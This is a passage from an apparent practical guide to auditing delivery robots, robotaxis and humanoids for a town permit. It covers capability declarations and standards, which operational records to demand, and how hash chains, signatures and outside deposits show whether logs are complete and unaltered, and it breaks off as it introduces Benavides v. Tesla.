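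An update can change the skills again. Under the European regulation, a change counts as a "substantial modification" only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it and it affects safety in specified ways. A planned update that gives a robot new abilities may fall outside that definition, so a town should not assume that an updated robot has been reassessed.

Manufacturers can reduce the problem by putting a separate limiter between the policy and the motors. The limiter checks each command and blocks any that would exceed the speed cap or take the robot into a closed street. The town can then test the limiter without understanding the policy. This works well for limits on speed and location, which are easy to measure, but poorly for limits on following people, because the limiter would itself have to recognise following and would make mistakes.

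### Driving levels and the operational design domain

The engineering association SAE International publishes the best-known format, a scale of driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. The levels classify a vehicle by who drives it and who takes over when something goes wrong. At Level 3, a person must be ready to take over on request. At Level 4, the system brings itself to safety, but only within its operational design domain. At Level 5, that domain has essentially no limits.

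The level doesn't specify how large the domain is. A shuttle that drives itself along 200 metres of private road in dry weather can be Level 4, and so can a robotaxi that covers a whole city. SAE also wrote the levels for road vehicles, so calling a pavement robot "Level 4" applies the term outside its intended scope.

The operational design domain is more informative. ISO 34503, an international standard from 2023, sorts the domain's conditions into scenery (such as road type and slope), environment (such as rain and light) and dynamic elements (such as traffic). For the invented town, the domain might be limited to pavements at least 1.5 metres wide, slopes up to 8%, rain up to 5 millimetres an hour, and no more than 20 people within 10 metres of the robot.

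An operator can supply all this without explaining how the robot detects that it has left the domain. A robot without a rain sensor can't distinguish 5 millimetres of rain an hour from 8, so it depends on a forecast or on a person watching the weather. For each condition, the declaration should specify who or what detects that the condition no longer holds, and what the robot must do next. The town also has to ask separately how well the robot performs inside the domain, because the list doesn't cover that.

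### Europe's movement-space rule

The Machinery Regulation requires the manufacturer to determine a machine's limits, including its intended use and foreseeable misuse, as part of a risk assessment. For autonomous mobile machines, the instructions must specify the intended travel areas, working areas and danger zones. Where appropriate, the manufacturer's technical file must describe the "capabilities and limitations" of an autonomous system whose safety depends on sensor data. The file is meant for national authorities, but a town could ask for that description with the permit application.

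Section 1.2.1 of Annex III prohibits the control systems of "self-evolving" machines from causing them to act beyond their "defined task and movement space". This is close to what a local auditor wants, because it limits what the machine does regardless of how the software reached its decision.

The rule depends heavily on how the manufacturer defines the space. If the space is defined as "public pavements", a robot in the closed school street is still within it. A task defined as "delivering goods" would likewise cover almost any trip. The company can therefore comply with the European rule while breaking the town's permit.

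It is also uncertain which machines the rule covers. *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* (Mahler, 2024) describes robot autonomy and self-evolving behaviour as central features of the regulation, yet neither the regulation's general definitions nor those in Annex III define "self-evolving". A manufacturer may call its trained policy fixed but retrain it every month, so the robots' behaviour still evolves in steps. A town can avoid the dispute by writing its own movement-space condition for every robot, with a map and a list of permitted tasks.

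### Transparency levels

Charisi and colleagues argue that a system should be transparent to each group of people in the way that group needs. Alan Winfield, a co-author who also helped propose the "ethical black box", later chaired the group that wrote IEEE 7001, a 2021 standard from the engineering association IEEE. The standard sets separate levels of transparency, from 0 to 5, for users, the public, safety certifiers, incident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. At level 3 for users, a robot can explain on request what it has just done. At level 4, it can also answer questions about what it would do in a hypothetical situation.

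A town could use the standard to ask for more transparency for investigators than for passers-by, who mostly need to know who owns the robot and whether it is recording. But the levels measure how well people can find out about a robot's behaviour, so a robot could score highly and still speed past the school. A robot's answer about a hypothetical situation also needs checking against what it does when the situation arises, particularly if a language model writes the answer.

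### China's intelligence grades for humanoids

China has gone furthest in grading what humanoids can do. Two grading guidelines came out in Shanghai around the start of 2025, according to Tongji University's *How Pudong Can Further Strengthen the Standardized Layout of Humanoid Robots* (2025). In May 2025 the China Institute of Electronics released a scheme that grades humanoids from L1 to L5. It uses 22 primary indicators to rate perception and cognition, decision-making and learning, execution, and interaction with people and other machines. China Daily's *First humanoid robot intelligence grading standard released* (2025) lists "capability declarations" among the scheme's uses.

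On 16 November 2026, the industry ministry issued its own standard, SJ/T 12355—2026, which took effect immediately. It covers the same four dimensions, but its levels run from L0 to L5, according to 中金在线's *工信部发布5项人形机器人标准* (2026). A draft national guideline proposes at least 100 key humanoid standards by 2028, including methods for grading capabilities, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026).

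A bare "L3" is therefore ambiguous, because it could refer to either Chinese scheme and other scales have similar numbers. *A Survey* (2025), a review of simulators used to train robots, describes a scale that runs up to IR-L4 and takes social skills into account, while the Chinese robot maker AgiBot uses G1 to G5. An operator should name the scheme and its year and give the rating for each dimension, because a robot with excellent balance may be poor at dealing with people.

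Even a complete intelligence grade describes how much a robot can do, whereas an audit of boundaries usually checks what it can't or must not do. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) proposes levels T0 to T5 for how strongly evidence supports trust in a capability. On that scale, a robot with a very general model may stay at T1 or T2 if its monitoring, fallback or control of changes is weak. A limited industrial robot could support a T4 claim within a narrow, well-tested domain. A town would learn more about a robot used among the public from its T level than from its intelligence grade, although it would need to see the evidence behind either.

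China's test standards may be more useful to auditors than its grades. YD/T 6770—2026, in force since 1 June 2026, sets out how to prepare the environment, build the task set, run the tests and calculate the scores, both in simulation and in real settings, according to 杭州网's *加速产业规模化 具身智能标准持续完善* (2026). Six national standards for humanoid robots take effect on 1 April 2027, including one on simulation test platforms, according to 新浪科技's *首批人形机器人领域国家标准发布* (2026). When a company reports a score together with such a method, others can repeat the test and compare the score with another company's.

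### Model cards

A model card is a short document that describes a trained model, its intended uses and its known limits. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in 2019, and developers of robot foundation models (large models trained on data from many tasks and often many robots) have adopted it. According to the card for OpenVLA, an open model from 2024, the model does not work on new types of robot, or in setups missing from its training data, without further training. Google DeepMind published a card with its 2025 report on Gemini Robotics.

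The OpenVLA warning is useful to an auditor because it names a condition in which the model will probably fail. *Humanoid Factors* (2026) recommends something similar for robot bodies. It sorts humanoids into four classes, including wheeled humanoids and full humanoids with legs, and asks researchers who report results on a variant to say how far those results apply to the full humanoid. If a shop's robot has wheels, the county may learn little about how it will tip over from a safety test on the legged version.

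A card usually describes the model as its developer released it. The operator may then have trained it further on local streets, added a speed limiter and hired remote staff, none of which would appear on the card. The town should ask for a card that covers the deployed version, and for a note of every change made since the original release.

### Four declarations from the invented town, rewritten

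The company's application and website describe the 40 robots in four declarations that no log could disprove. The town and the company rewrite each declaration to specify a quantity, a condition and a source of evidence.

| Original wording | Quantity | Condition | Source of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Robots travel at a safe walking pace" | At most 6 km/h in every one-second reading | Any slope in the permitted area, any load up to the declared maximum | Speed log, checked against an inspector's timing |
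| "Robots avoid schools at busy times" | No entries | The mapped school street, 14:45 to 15:45 on school days | Position log, crossing guard's notes |
| "Robots do not identify or follow people" | No face templates; no track of a pedestrian kept for more than 10 seconds after the person leaves view | On the robots and on every server that receives their images | Software inventory, stored data, planned routes |
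| "Robots drive themselves and learn from every delivery" | No remote steering commands; no change to the control software between numbered updates | All service hours, including when a robot is stuck | Remote-desk commands, software version records |

The speed statement needs a tolerance. If the sensor can be wrong by 0.2 km/h, the parties might agree that only readings above 6.2 km/h count as breaches. Otherwise the company will be accused of breaches that are only sensor error, which is a fair reason for operators to resist exact numbers. The school-street statement also needs a margin, because satellite positioning can be several metres out between buildings. The company could agree to keep the robots at least 5 metres outside the boundary.

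"Follow" is the hardest word to make testable, because a robot and a pedestrian may just be going the same way. The parties add that a robot does not change its planned route because of where a particular person goes, except to pass or avoid that person. An auditor can check this by comparing the planned route before and after the robot met the pedestrian. The company also asks to keep tracks for longer after a collision, which is reasonable if the statement lists this exception.

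The promise that the robots learn from every delivery is mostly marketing, because no robot learns while it is on the street. The company collects recordings, trains a new version at its headquarters and installs it on all 40 robots at once, so the whole fleet may behave differently the morning after an update.

A company can also make a statement testable but useless by setting a limit that is too easy to meet, such as promising that a robot will stop within 20 metres when it normally stops within one metre. The town should ask for the measured performance beside each limit and question any large gap. It should also keep a general duty to operate safely in the permit, because four precise statements will not cover a hazard that nobody thought of.

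The company signs the statements for a named software version and must confirm or amend them before installing another. If it can't say whether the new version still discards pedestrian tracks after 10 seconds, the town can bar robots running that version from the pavement until the company finds out.

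## Choose the records to demand

The town's rewritten statements describe the evidence in only a word or two, such as "speed log" or "stored data". A company could satisfy "speed log" with ten readings a second or with one average per delivery, and the average would hide a robot that sped past the school. So the town has to specify which records it wants, how often the robot must make them and how long the company must keep them. It should not ask for everything, because a part-time inspector could never watch all the video, and most of it would show people who have nothing to do with the audit.

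### What each layer of records can answer

Most of these records come from the robot's loop of sensing, planning and moving, and the rest come from the people and systems that support it. The table applies each layer to the parent's complaint about 15:10.

| Layer | Typical contents | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | Camera images, laser distances | What was in front of the robot? |
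| Estimated position and surroundings | Place on the map, list of detected objects | Where did the software place the robot, and had it detected the children? |
| Chosen plan | Path, target speed, sometimes rejected paths | Did the planned route include the closed street? |
| Motor commands | Commanded and measured wheel speed | How fast did the robot go, and did it follow the plan? |
| Safety-system actions | Emergency stops, blocked commands, faults | Did the limiter try to keep the robot out? |
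| Software versions | Version and installation time of each program, map and setting | Did the robot have the map that shows the closure? |
| Remote-staff screens and messages | Images shown, questions, answers, commands | Did a person suggest the route or steer? |
| Maintenance | Repairs, calibrations, replaced parts | Were the sensors accurate? |

An auditor can often find a fault by comparing two layers of records. Suppose the camera images show the school gate while the position estimate puts the robot on the open street beside it. The planner would then apply the rules for the wrong street, and a town that had asked only for position records would wrongly clear the company.

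Maintenance records can cast doubt on every speed in the log. Many robots calculate their speed by multiplying how fast a wheel turns by its circumference. If a technician fits wheels that are 5% larger and nobody updates the circumference setting, a robot moving at 6.2 km/h will log 5.9 km/h.

To judge whether remote staff made a reasonable decision, an auditor needs records of what they saw, as well as the time and type of each command. In the Austin school-bus case of January 2026, a remote agent gave a wrong answer, which an auditor could not fairly judge without the images on the agent's screen at the time.

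### The ethical black box

In *The case for an ethical black box* (2017), Winfield and Jirotka proposed that every robot carry the equivalent of a flight recorder. It would continuously record the robot's sensor readings and internal status, so that investigators could discover how and why the robot had caused an accident. Their project then built recorders for two small robots, the e-puck and the MIRO, according to Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022). Winfield, van Maris and colleagues drew on that experience to write a draft standard, and invited comments on it in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (2022). The draft covers service robots designed to interact with people, such as a humanoid shop assistant. A town can also borrow from it for delivery robots, although they fit that description less well.

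One record in the recorder identifies the robot, its manufacturer and a responsible person. Another gives the number of stored records and the dates of the oldest and newest. All the others describe the robot's operation, with fields for the commanded and actual position of each motor, the battery level, several kinds of sensor, sound clips, camera stills, typed or spoken commands, the robot's replies, and a numeric code and optional reason for each decision.

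Nearly all the operational fields are optional, so a manufacturer could meet the draft's minimum by storing only time stamps and checksums. The draft also has no field for the robot's position, which is the data the town needs most, though a manufacturer could record it in a custom field. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), an earlier paper from the same project, included position among the data a recorder should keep.

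The suggested recording rates are slow for a street. By default, the recorder might save motor and short-range sensor readings every two seconds and a camera image every ten. A robot at 6 km/h covers 3.3 metres in two seconds and almost 17 metres in ten, so it could pass a child between two images. When the memory is full, each new entry replaces the oldest. At the default rates, a ten-hour day produces 18,000 sets of readings and 3,600 images, so a recorder with room for 100,000 entries would start overwriting during the fifth working day. The draft sets no minimum capacity, so a permit has to set one.

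Winfield and van Maris's group intended the recorder mainly for accidents and near misses, where investigators know roughly which minutes to examine. In *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024), volunteers combined the recorder's data with witness interviews after a staged accident. The recorder's other uses in the draft are debugging and helping a robot explain its actions to a user who asks. An audit also looks for breaches that nobody noticed, so the town needs an unbroken record of the whole month.

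The draft's rule that data must flow only from the robot to the recorder would suit any permit. The recorder then cannot affect how the robot behaves, so a company cannot blame the town's logging requirement for a malfunction.

*Deploying Robots in Everyday Environments* (Mitrevski, Thoduka and colleagues, 2022) describes a prototype recorder for robots that move beds and trolleys around hospitals. The recorder is meant to have its own power supply, and a configuration file lists every data source and its maximum rate. Filters can discard readings that have barely changed, which saves space but could mislead an auditor. If a filter ignores speed changes below 0.5 km/h, the log will still show 5.8 km/h after a robot speeds up from 5.8 to 6.2. The town should therefore ask for the configuration file and the filter settings along with the data.

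### Crash recorders in cars

A robotaxi may already carry an event data recorder, which saves a few seconds of speed, braking and similar readings around a crash. American rules don't require a recorder, but they standardise what it records in vehicles that have one. The existing standard is two readings a second for the five seconds before a crash. NHTSA found that five seconds of data often missed critical manoeuvres in crashes at junctions, and it has raised the requirement to ten readings a second for 20 seconds. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) requires a quarter of a manufacturer's vehicles with recorders to meet the new standard from September 2028, and all of them from September 2031, with later dates for small manufacturers.

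The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), whose vehicle rules many countries apply, sets out the triggers in *UN Regulation No 160* (2021). The recorder saves an event when the vehicle's speed changes by more than 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds, an airbag or similar restraint fires, or a device that protects pedestrians deploys. It must hold at least three events, and a new event can overwrite an old one unless the old one was serious enough to lock the memory. The regulation leaves out location, date, time, sound and video, so a town could not match an event to a complaint from this data alone.

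The 8 km/h trigger would be nearly useless on a pavement robot, because a robot that hits a wall at 6 km/h and stops dead changes speed by only 6 km/h. The trigger can also miss a robotaxi hitting a person. A 2,000 kg car that strikes a 70 kg pedestrian at 30 km/h loses about 1 km/h from the impact (30 × 70 ÷ 2,070), and hard braking removes only about another 5 km/h in 150 milliseconds. Unless the car has a protective device such as a pop-up bonnet, the recorder may save nothing. A 2026 proposal, UNECE's *UN R160*, would expand the data on collisions with pedestrians and cyclists and raise the recording rates.

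### Data storage for automated driving

Automated vehicles may also need a separate store of data about the driving system. A UNECE working group described the store's main purpose as monitoring safety performance and identifying when the system was in control. In Britain, according to TRL's *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, a record showing that the system was driving would make the company behind it liable instead of the person on board.

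The early rules mostly require a list of changes in control. For cars that keep themselves in lane on motorways, UNECE requires an entry whenever the system turns on or off, prompts the driver to take over, starts an emergency manoeuvre or fails. Each entry includes the software version and a time accurate to one second. A car might speed steadily for ten minutes with the system on without creating an entry.

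In 2022 the European Union adopted rules for fully automated vehicles that add the position of each event, the system's requests to remote staff, and the staff's inputs. They recommend room for 2,500 time stamps, enough for six months at about 14 a day. A vehicle that sent 20 questions a day and received 20 answers would fill that space in about two months. The rules also don't require the vehicle to record the wording of the messages, so in a case like the one in Austin, it would have to record that an agent had replied, but not that the reply was "No".

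The UN's vehicle forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). UNECE's *DSSAD guidance document* recommends recording both a time-stamped list of events, such as leaving the operational design domain, and detailed readings around triggers such as collisions. A proposed correction to the draft regulation made images mandatory from seven seconds before a trigger to seven seconds after it, according to UNECE. The drafters changed the data-recording specifications again shortly before the vote, as UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026) notes. A city citing the resulting Regulation No 185 should therefore use the final text.

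American cities cannot rely on these rules yet. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* explains that the companion regulation, which the United States helped negotiate, does not automatically change American law. All these rules concern road vehicles, so a town with pavement robots or humanoids has to write its own list of records.

### What a learned policy can record

Software with hand-written rules can log the rule behind each action. Charisi and colleagues describe a design in which the software ranks principles such as avoiding harm and avoiding damage to property, then picks the action that violates them least. The software could log every option and the principle each would violate.

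A learned policy has no such rule to log, but the robot can record the policy's inputs, outputs and version. An engineer can then replay the event by feeding the recorded inputs to the same version. If the output differs from the recorded one, something is missing from the record or the company has supplied the wrong version. If it matches, the engineer can change the inputs to test what caused the robot's action. Suppose a robot turned left as a pedestrian approached. The engineer can edit the pedestrian out of the images and run the policy again. If the policy still outputs a left turn, the pedestrian probably did not cause it.

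Ordinary street video is not enough for replay, because compression changes the images and the policy may react differently to them than it did to the originals. The engineer also needs earlier images if the policy uses them, and the random numbers it used if it makes random choices. Replay works only for the first moments after an edit. Once the robot would have taken a different path, the recorded images no longer match what its cameras would have seen, and the engineer needs a simulator.

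The ethical black box's decision field allows a written reason, such as "obstacle detected". In hand-written software, the lines of code that turn the robot can also record that reason. A company might use a language model to write reasons for a learned policy, but the model would run separately from the policy, so its reasons could be plausible but wrong. The model might write that the robot slowed for a child when the policy had reacted to a shadow on the kerb. The log should label such text as generated. An auditor can use it to decide what to test by replay, but should not treat it as proof of the cause.

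### Storage for 40 robots

One compressed video stream at 5 megabits a second produces 22.5 GB per robot in a ten-hour day (5 million bits × 36,000 seconds ÷ 8). Over 30 days, the fleet's 40 robots would produce 27 TB, and a second camera on each would double that. A state record is a line of figures such as time, position and speed. If each record takes 1 kB and the robot saves ten a second, it produces 360 MB a day. The fleet would produce about 430 GB in 30 days, less than a sixtieth of the video from one camera per robot.

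Privacy is a stronger objection than cost to keeping all the video. A company could afford to store 27 TB, but the files would contain 12,000 hours of people walking past. State records are also more useful for most of the town's questions, since a computer can check every record for speeding or entry into the school street. At ten records a second, a robot travelling at 6 km/h moves only 17 centimetres between records. The town should therefore require the company to keep continuous state records, but to keep most video only around triggers, which are events that make the system save a clip.

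If each robot has 20 triggers a day and saves a minute of video each time, the clips add 900 GB a month. To include the seconds before a trigger, the robot must already be recording to temporary memory. Carmakers told NHTSA that saving a longer period before a crash could require more reserve power, because data in temporary memory disappears if the electrical system fails. A robot crushed by a truck could lose its most important video in the same way, so the town should require storage that keeps its data when the power fails.

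A recording trigger that fires too easily wastes storage. OICA and CLEPA, associations of vehicle makers and suppliers, argue in *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026) that sudden deceleration is too sensitive a trigger for heavy vehicles when the recorder must store several months of data. Pavement robots brake often too. If braking triggered 300 separate one-minute clips a day, the company would keep half of all its video.

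Collision and hard-braking triggers would still miss many events that matter to the town:

- A robot enters the closed street at a legal speed. A trigger at the mapped boundary would catch this, unless the position estimate is wrong.
- A robot blocks a wheelchair user for ten minutes. It neither hits anything nor brakes, so the town needs a trigger for standing still too long outside a delivery stop.
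- A child jumps out of the way of a robot that never slows. A trigger for passing close to a person would work only if the software detected the child, and the failure to detect the child may be the reason the robot didn't slow.
- A robot follows a pedestrian for three streets. Each second looks normal, and only the planned routes over several minutes would reveal the pattern.

Two additions would reduce these gaps. Each robot could keep its last three working days of video, which takes 67.5 GB, and overwrite it unless somebody asks for it. A complaint within that time would act as a trigger, even if the robot's software had detected nothing. The robot could also save five minutes of video a day at a random time that neither it nor the operator can predict. These clips would give the auditor 100 hours of ordinary operation each month and take up another 225 GB. The state records, triggered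 clips and random clips would together take about 1.6 TB a month, or 6% of the space that continuous video needs.

### A model request list

The town could attach this list to its permit so the company knows which records to keep. The town would still request records only for the robots and hours it needs.

| Record | Fields | Rate | Keep for |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Robot number, time, position and its likely error, commanded and measured speed, planned route, distance to nearest detected person, who is in control | Ten a second | 6 months |
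| Decisions and safety actions | Decision code, reason and whether software generated it, blocked commands, emergency stops, faults | Every occurrence | 6 months |
| Remote staff | Staff number, images shown, question, answer or command, times sent and received | Every contact | 12 months |
| Software | Versions of programs, maps and settings, logging configuration, who changed them and when | Every change | 5 years, like the EU's log of safety software |
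| Triggered clips | Video and the policy's original inputs, from 30 seconds before to 30 seconds after | Every trigger | 90 days, or until any related case closes |
| Random clips | Video | Five minutes per robot per day | 60 days |
| Recent video | Video | Continuous | 3 working days |
| Maintenance | Repairs, wheel sizes, calibrations | Every job | 3 years |

The original inputs may take up much more space than compressed video, so the company should estimate their size before the parties agree on how long to keep them.

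**Format.** The company should supply the state records as a plain table that common software can open. Each row should cover one moment, and each column should hold one value, with its name and unit at the top. Mitrevski and colleagues flatten their robots' nested messages in a similar way to make searches simpler. Missing readings should be left blank. If the software writes a zero instead, a robot with a broken speed sensor will seem to be standing still.

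**Clock.** All times should be in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), and the clocks on the robots and the remote desk should agree to within a tenth of a second. If the desk's clock runs three seconds slow, the log will show steering commands three seconds too early, and a command sent after a turn could appear to have caused it. The company should check the clocks daily and log any difference. Winfield and colleagues record both the recorder's time and the robot's time for a similar reason.

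**Key to the codes.** Their draft leaves the meaning of each decision code to the manufacturer or operator, so the company should supply a key for every software version, covering decisions, faults and types of remote command. Suppose code 0020 means "turn left" in March and "emergency stop" after an update in April. An auditor who read April's log with the March key would count every emergency stop as a left turn.

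## Check that the records are complete and unaltered

Suppose the company sends the log for the afternoon of the parent's complaint, and it shows the robot in the closed street at less than 6 km/h. Before relying on it, the auditor needs to know whether anyone changed the log after the robot wrote it, whether anything is missing, and whether the entries were true when the robot wrote them. Cryptographic checks are good at detecting changes and can detect some missing entries. They do very little to detect entries that were false from the start, so a log with wrong speeds from a faulty sensor can pass them all.

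### How a hash chain exposes a change

A hash function turns any data into a short code, called a hash or fingerprint. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces 64 characters whether the input is one line or a year of video. The same input always gives the same fingerprint, and changing a single digit of the input gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second input that matches a given fingerprint.

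In a hash chain, the robot calculates each entry's fingerprint from the entry and the previous fingerprint, so each fingerprint depends on the whole log up to that point. The table shows five entries, recorded a minute apart, with invented four-character fingerprints.

| Entry | Time | Street | Speed (km/h) | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15:08 | Mill Road | 5.6 | none | a41c |
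| 2 | 15:09 | School street | 7.0 | a41c | 7e90 |
| 3 | 15:10 | School street | 5.9 | 7e90 | c25b |
| 4 | 15:11 | School street | 5.8 | c25b | 18fd |
| 5 | 15:12 | Mill Road | 5.7 | 18fd | 93a6 |

An employee changes the speed in entry 2 from 7.0 to 5.9 and deletes entry 4. The auditor's program recalculates the fingerprint of entry 2 and gets d037, which does not match the stored 7e90. It also finds that the numbering jumps from 3 to 5, and that entry 5 lists the previous entry's fingerprint as 18fd, while entry 3's is c25b. The program has located both alterations, but it can't recover the original speed or the deleted entry.

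A more careful employee would renumber the entries and recalculate every fingerprint from entry 2 onwards. The forged log might end in 5b72 instead of 93a6, and it would pass every internal check. Li (2026) describes a hash-chained log for robots in *Traceable World State* and acknowledges that anyone who can replace the whole log and all outside copies of its fingerprints can build a new, consistent chain. Deleting the end of the log takes even less work, because entries 1 to 4 are still a valid chain without entry 5.

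The draft ethical black box by Winfield and colleagues gives each record a non-cryptographic checksum. This catches accidental damage, but anyone who edits a record can calculate a new checksum to match.

The auditor should check the original file before converting it. If a spreadsheet turns 5.80 into 5.8, the fingerprints will no longer match, even though nobody has tampered with the records.

### Signatures and outside deposit

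A digital signature shows which device or person approved a record. The robot signs a fingerprint of the record with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Someone without the secret key cannot forge an entry, and the company cannot easily disown a log that its robot signed. But a company that controls the key can alter the log and sign it again. *Black Block Recorder* (White, Caiazza and colleagues, 2019) lists this among the special threats to robot logs, since a manufacturer could alter its robot's log this way after an accident.

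The remedy is to send the latest fingerprint regularly to someone the company does not control. If the town had received 93a6 just after entry 5, the forged log ending in 5b72 would not match it. The town would then know that something had changed since the previous deposit, but not which entry. If each of the 40 robots sent a fingerprint every five minutes, the town would receive 144,000 in the month, or about 9 MB at 64 characters each. The company could still alter entries in the minutes before a deposit, so a collision or emergency stop should trigger one immediately.

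Trade secrecy and privacy are poor reasons to refuse to share a log's fingerprint, because nobody can read the log from it. White and colleagues start each chain with a random number so that logs with similar beginnings do not produce recognisably similar fingerprints.

The depositary should not be the company's own log service. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a proposal for recording what AI software agents do, notes that Amazon's CloudTrail protects cloud logs with fingerprints but requires users to trust Amazon as the operator. Users cannot rely on an operator that is a party to the dispute.

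Several research groups use a blockchain, a ledger that many computers hold jointly, so that no single party has to be trusted. In *Enhancing Trust in Autonomous Agents*, Fernández-Becerra, González-Santamarta and colleagues (2024) put proofs of a mobile robot's records on a public blockchain. They warn that in a closed blockchain, authorised members could change one block and recalculate those that follow. A town can more simply have each fingerprint sent to both the town clerk and a university archive. The second copy also protects the company if it suspects that the town has altered a deposit.

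Deposits can work even when the town protects privacy by requesting only the entries from inside the school street. The town cannot check a simple chain without every entry, so the robot can make one fingerprint of each entry and a second that links the first into the chain. The company then supplies only the fingerprints of the entries it withholds. The robot should mix a random number into each entry's fingerprint, or the town could work out a withheld position by fingerprinting all the likely ones and looking for a match. *Accountability of Things* (2023) describes a design for smart devices that also makes two fingerprints per entry and sends the entry's own fingerprint to an outside "log notary".

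A Merkle tree allows shorter proofs than a simple chain. It combines fingerprints in pairs until one remains, so about 19 other fingerprints are enough to prove that an entry belongs to a log of 360,000 entries. White and colleagues chose a simple chain because it keeps the robot's work per entry constant as the log grows.

### Sequence numbers and clocks

Each robot should number its entries in a single series that continues after a restart. At ten records a second, a ten-hour day should contain 360,000 entries. If one day's log has 342,000, half an hour of records is missing. If the numbers jump by 18,000 at the gap, the robot wrote those entries and they disappeared later. If the numbers continue without a jump, the robot wrote nothing during the gap, perhaps because it was off. The auditor should then compare the robot's positions before and after the gap. If they are a kilometre apart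 and nobody carried the robot, it drove that distance without recording it.

Numbering does not reveal that the software never recorded an event or that a company showed only part of a file, as in the dispute over Cruise's crash video. If the robot deposited a fingerprint of the whole clip, a shortened copy will not match it.

Clock corrections can look like tampering. To synchronise its clock, a robot sends a message to a time server and notes when the reply arrives. Suppose the robot's clock reads 15:10:00.0 when it sends the message and 15:10:00.2 when it gets the reply, which the server stamped at 15:10:03.1. If the message took equally long in each direction, the robot's clock read 15:10:00.1 when the server stamped the reply, so it is three seconds slow. After the correction, the log's timestamps will skip three seconds, but the consecutive entry numbers will show that no entries are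 missing.

A wrong clock can hide a breach. If somebody sets a robot's clock 40 minutes fast, a visit to the school street at 15:10 will be logged at 15:50, after the street has reopened. The hash chain protects the wrong time from alteration just as it would the right one. But if the town received a fingerprint covering that entry at 15:15, the entry cannot have been made at 15:50. The depositary must therefore use its own clock to record when each fingerprint arrives. White and colleagues note that a blockchain preserves the order of events but does not guarantee their exact time.

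### What secure logging costs

Operators may object that all this will slow their robots down. The published measurements suggest that any slowdown depends on the design and that storage is hardly a problem.

Li tested the chained log on 103 simulated runs of the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot. In separate trials on each log, Li changed a record, deleted one from the middle, swapped two adjacent records and duplicated one. The checks detected all 412 alterations, and the chained log took 1.72% more space than a plain one. None were detected in the plain log, but it had no integrity checks, so the comparison does not show that Li's design is better than other secure logs. Li did not test removing records from the end of the log.

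Writing fifty entries took a median of 894 milliseconds, compared with about 6 for the plain log, because the prototype rechecks the whole chain before it adds each entry. In another test, 500 entries took 52 seconds on a fast computer. At the town's rate of ten records a second, a robot produces 500 entries in 50 seconds, so the prototype would fall behind within the first minute. Li suggests fixes, such as adding entries in batches.

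Protecting records in batches can add very little data. In *Agent-Native Telemetry* (2026), which covers automated computer operations, not robots, a system that protects records in batches of 256 adds 0.672 bytes per record, less than 0.1% of a 1 kB robot record. One processor core took in and stored 284,000 records a second, compared with the 400 a second that the invented fleet produces.

Protecting logs against crashes takes more computing time. A person who has deleted recent entries might crash the recorder and blame the loss on the crash. *Secure Logging with Security against Adaptive Crash Attack* (2019) describes a logging method designed for this threat. It took about 20 times as long as plain logging on a desktop computer and 17 times as long on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, although the paper describes it as light enough for such devices. A town could reserve this method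 for records of collisions, emergency stops and remote commands.

### Entries that were false when written

If the logging software subtracts 1 km/h from each speed before writing it, the hash chain will protect the wrong figures. A signature may prove which sensor a reading came from, but not that the sensor was accurate.

Regular deposits make lying harder. A company that must commit to its log every five minutes would have to falsify entries before knowing which minutes anyone will ask about. It would have to falsify every entry, or program the robot to recognise events the company would want to hide.

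The auditor can look for contradictions between fields. A robot that logs a steady 5.9 km/h for ten minutes should cover about 983 metres. If its logged positions put it 1,150 metres further along the route, its average speed was 6.9 km/h. A ten-minute stretch works better than a ten-second one because errors of a few metres in position matter less. This check fails if the company has altered both fields consistently, or if both depend on the same faulty wheel sensor. In either case, the auditor needs evidence from outside the robot, such as an inspector's timing or a bus camera.

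### Match the installed software to the declared version

The company signed its four statements for a named software version, so the auditor has to confirm that the robots were running it. The European Union's Machinery Regulation will help with machines sold from January 2027. Section 1.1.9 of Annex III requires a machine to identify the installed software needed for its safe operation and to make this information easily accessible at all times. The machine must also keep evidence of interventions in its software, including changes to its configuration. If a technician raises the speed setting from 6 to 10 km/h, the machine should keep evidence of the change even though the program stays the same. A similar requirement covers interventions in hardware that gives access to critical software, such as a service port.

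Section 1.2.1 restricts its logs to national authorities, but section 1.1.9 sets no such limit on this information. A town can reasonably ask to see the version on the robot or in the operator's app, although the section gives it no right to demand this. The machine only has to identify software it needs for safety, so the list could lawfully omit a face-matching program. The section also doesn't specify how the machine must record interventions, so a town that wants a hash chain has to ask for one.

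Two different programs can have the same version number, so when the company signs its statements, it should give the town a fingerprint of every program, learned policy, map and settings file in the declared version. During the audit, a technician copies the files from a robot while the auditor watches, and the auditor calculates their fingerprints on a separate computer. Having the robot calculate its own fingerprints is quicker but less reliable, because altered software could repeat the declared ones. Wheel sizes and sensor calibrations differ between robots, so the company should keep them in a separate file. Otherwise every robot will appear to have the wrong settings.

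The auditor should pick the robots to check at random. If four of the 40 run undeclared software, checking ten robots gives about a 70% chance of finding at least one, and checking 20 gives about a 95% chance. The company's update records can then show which version each robot had on the day of the complaint.

A remote update during the audit can spoil this work. If the company installs version 4.3 overnight, the next day's street test will use different software from the version that produced the logs. The update may have removed the fault or introduced a new one. It can also overwrite old data. The permit could require the company to postpone updates to the sampled robots until the auditor has finished. Because this would delay urgent security fixes, the permit should allow them if the company warns the auditor, saves a full copy of the old software and keeps one unmodified robot off the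 street for testing.

### The crash data in Benavides v. Tesla

A lawsuit over a fatal Tesla crash shows how a company can say it has no data when the data exists. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Tesla's Autopilot driver-assistance system on when the car hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

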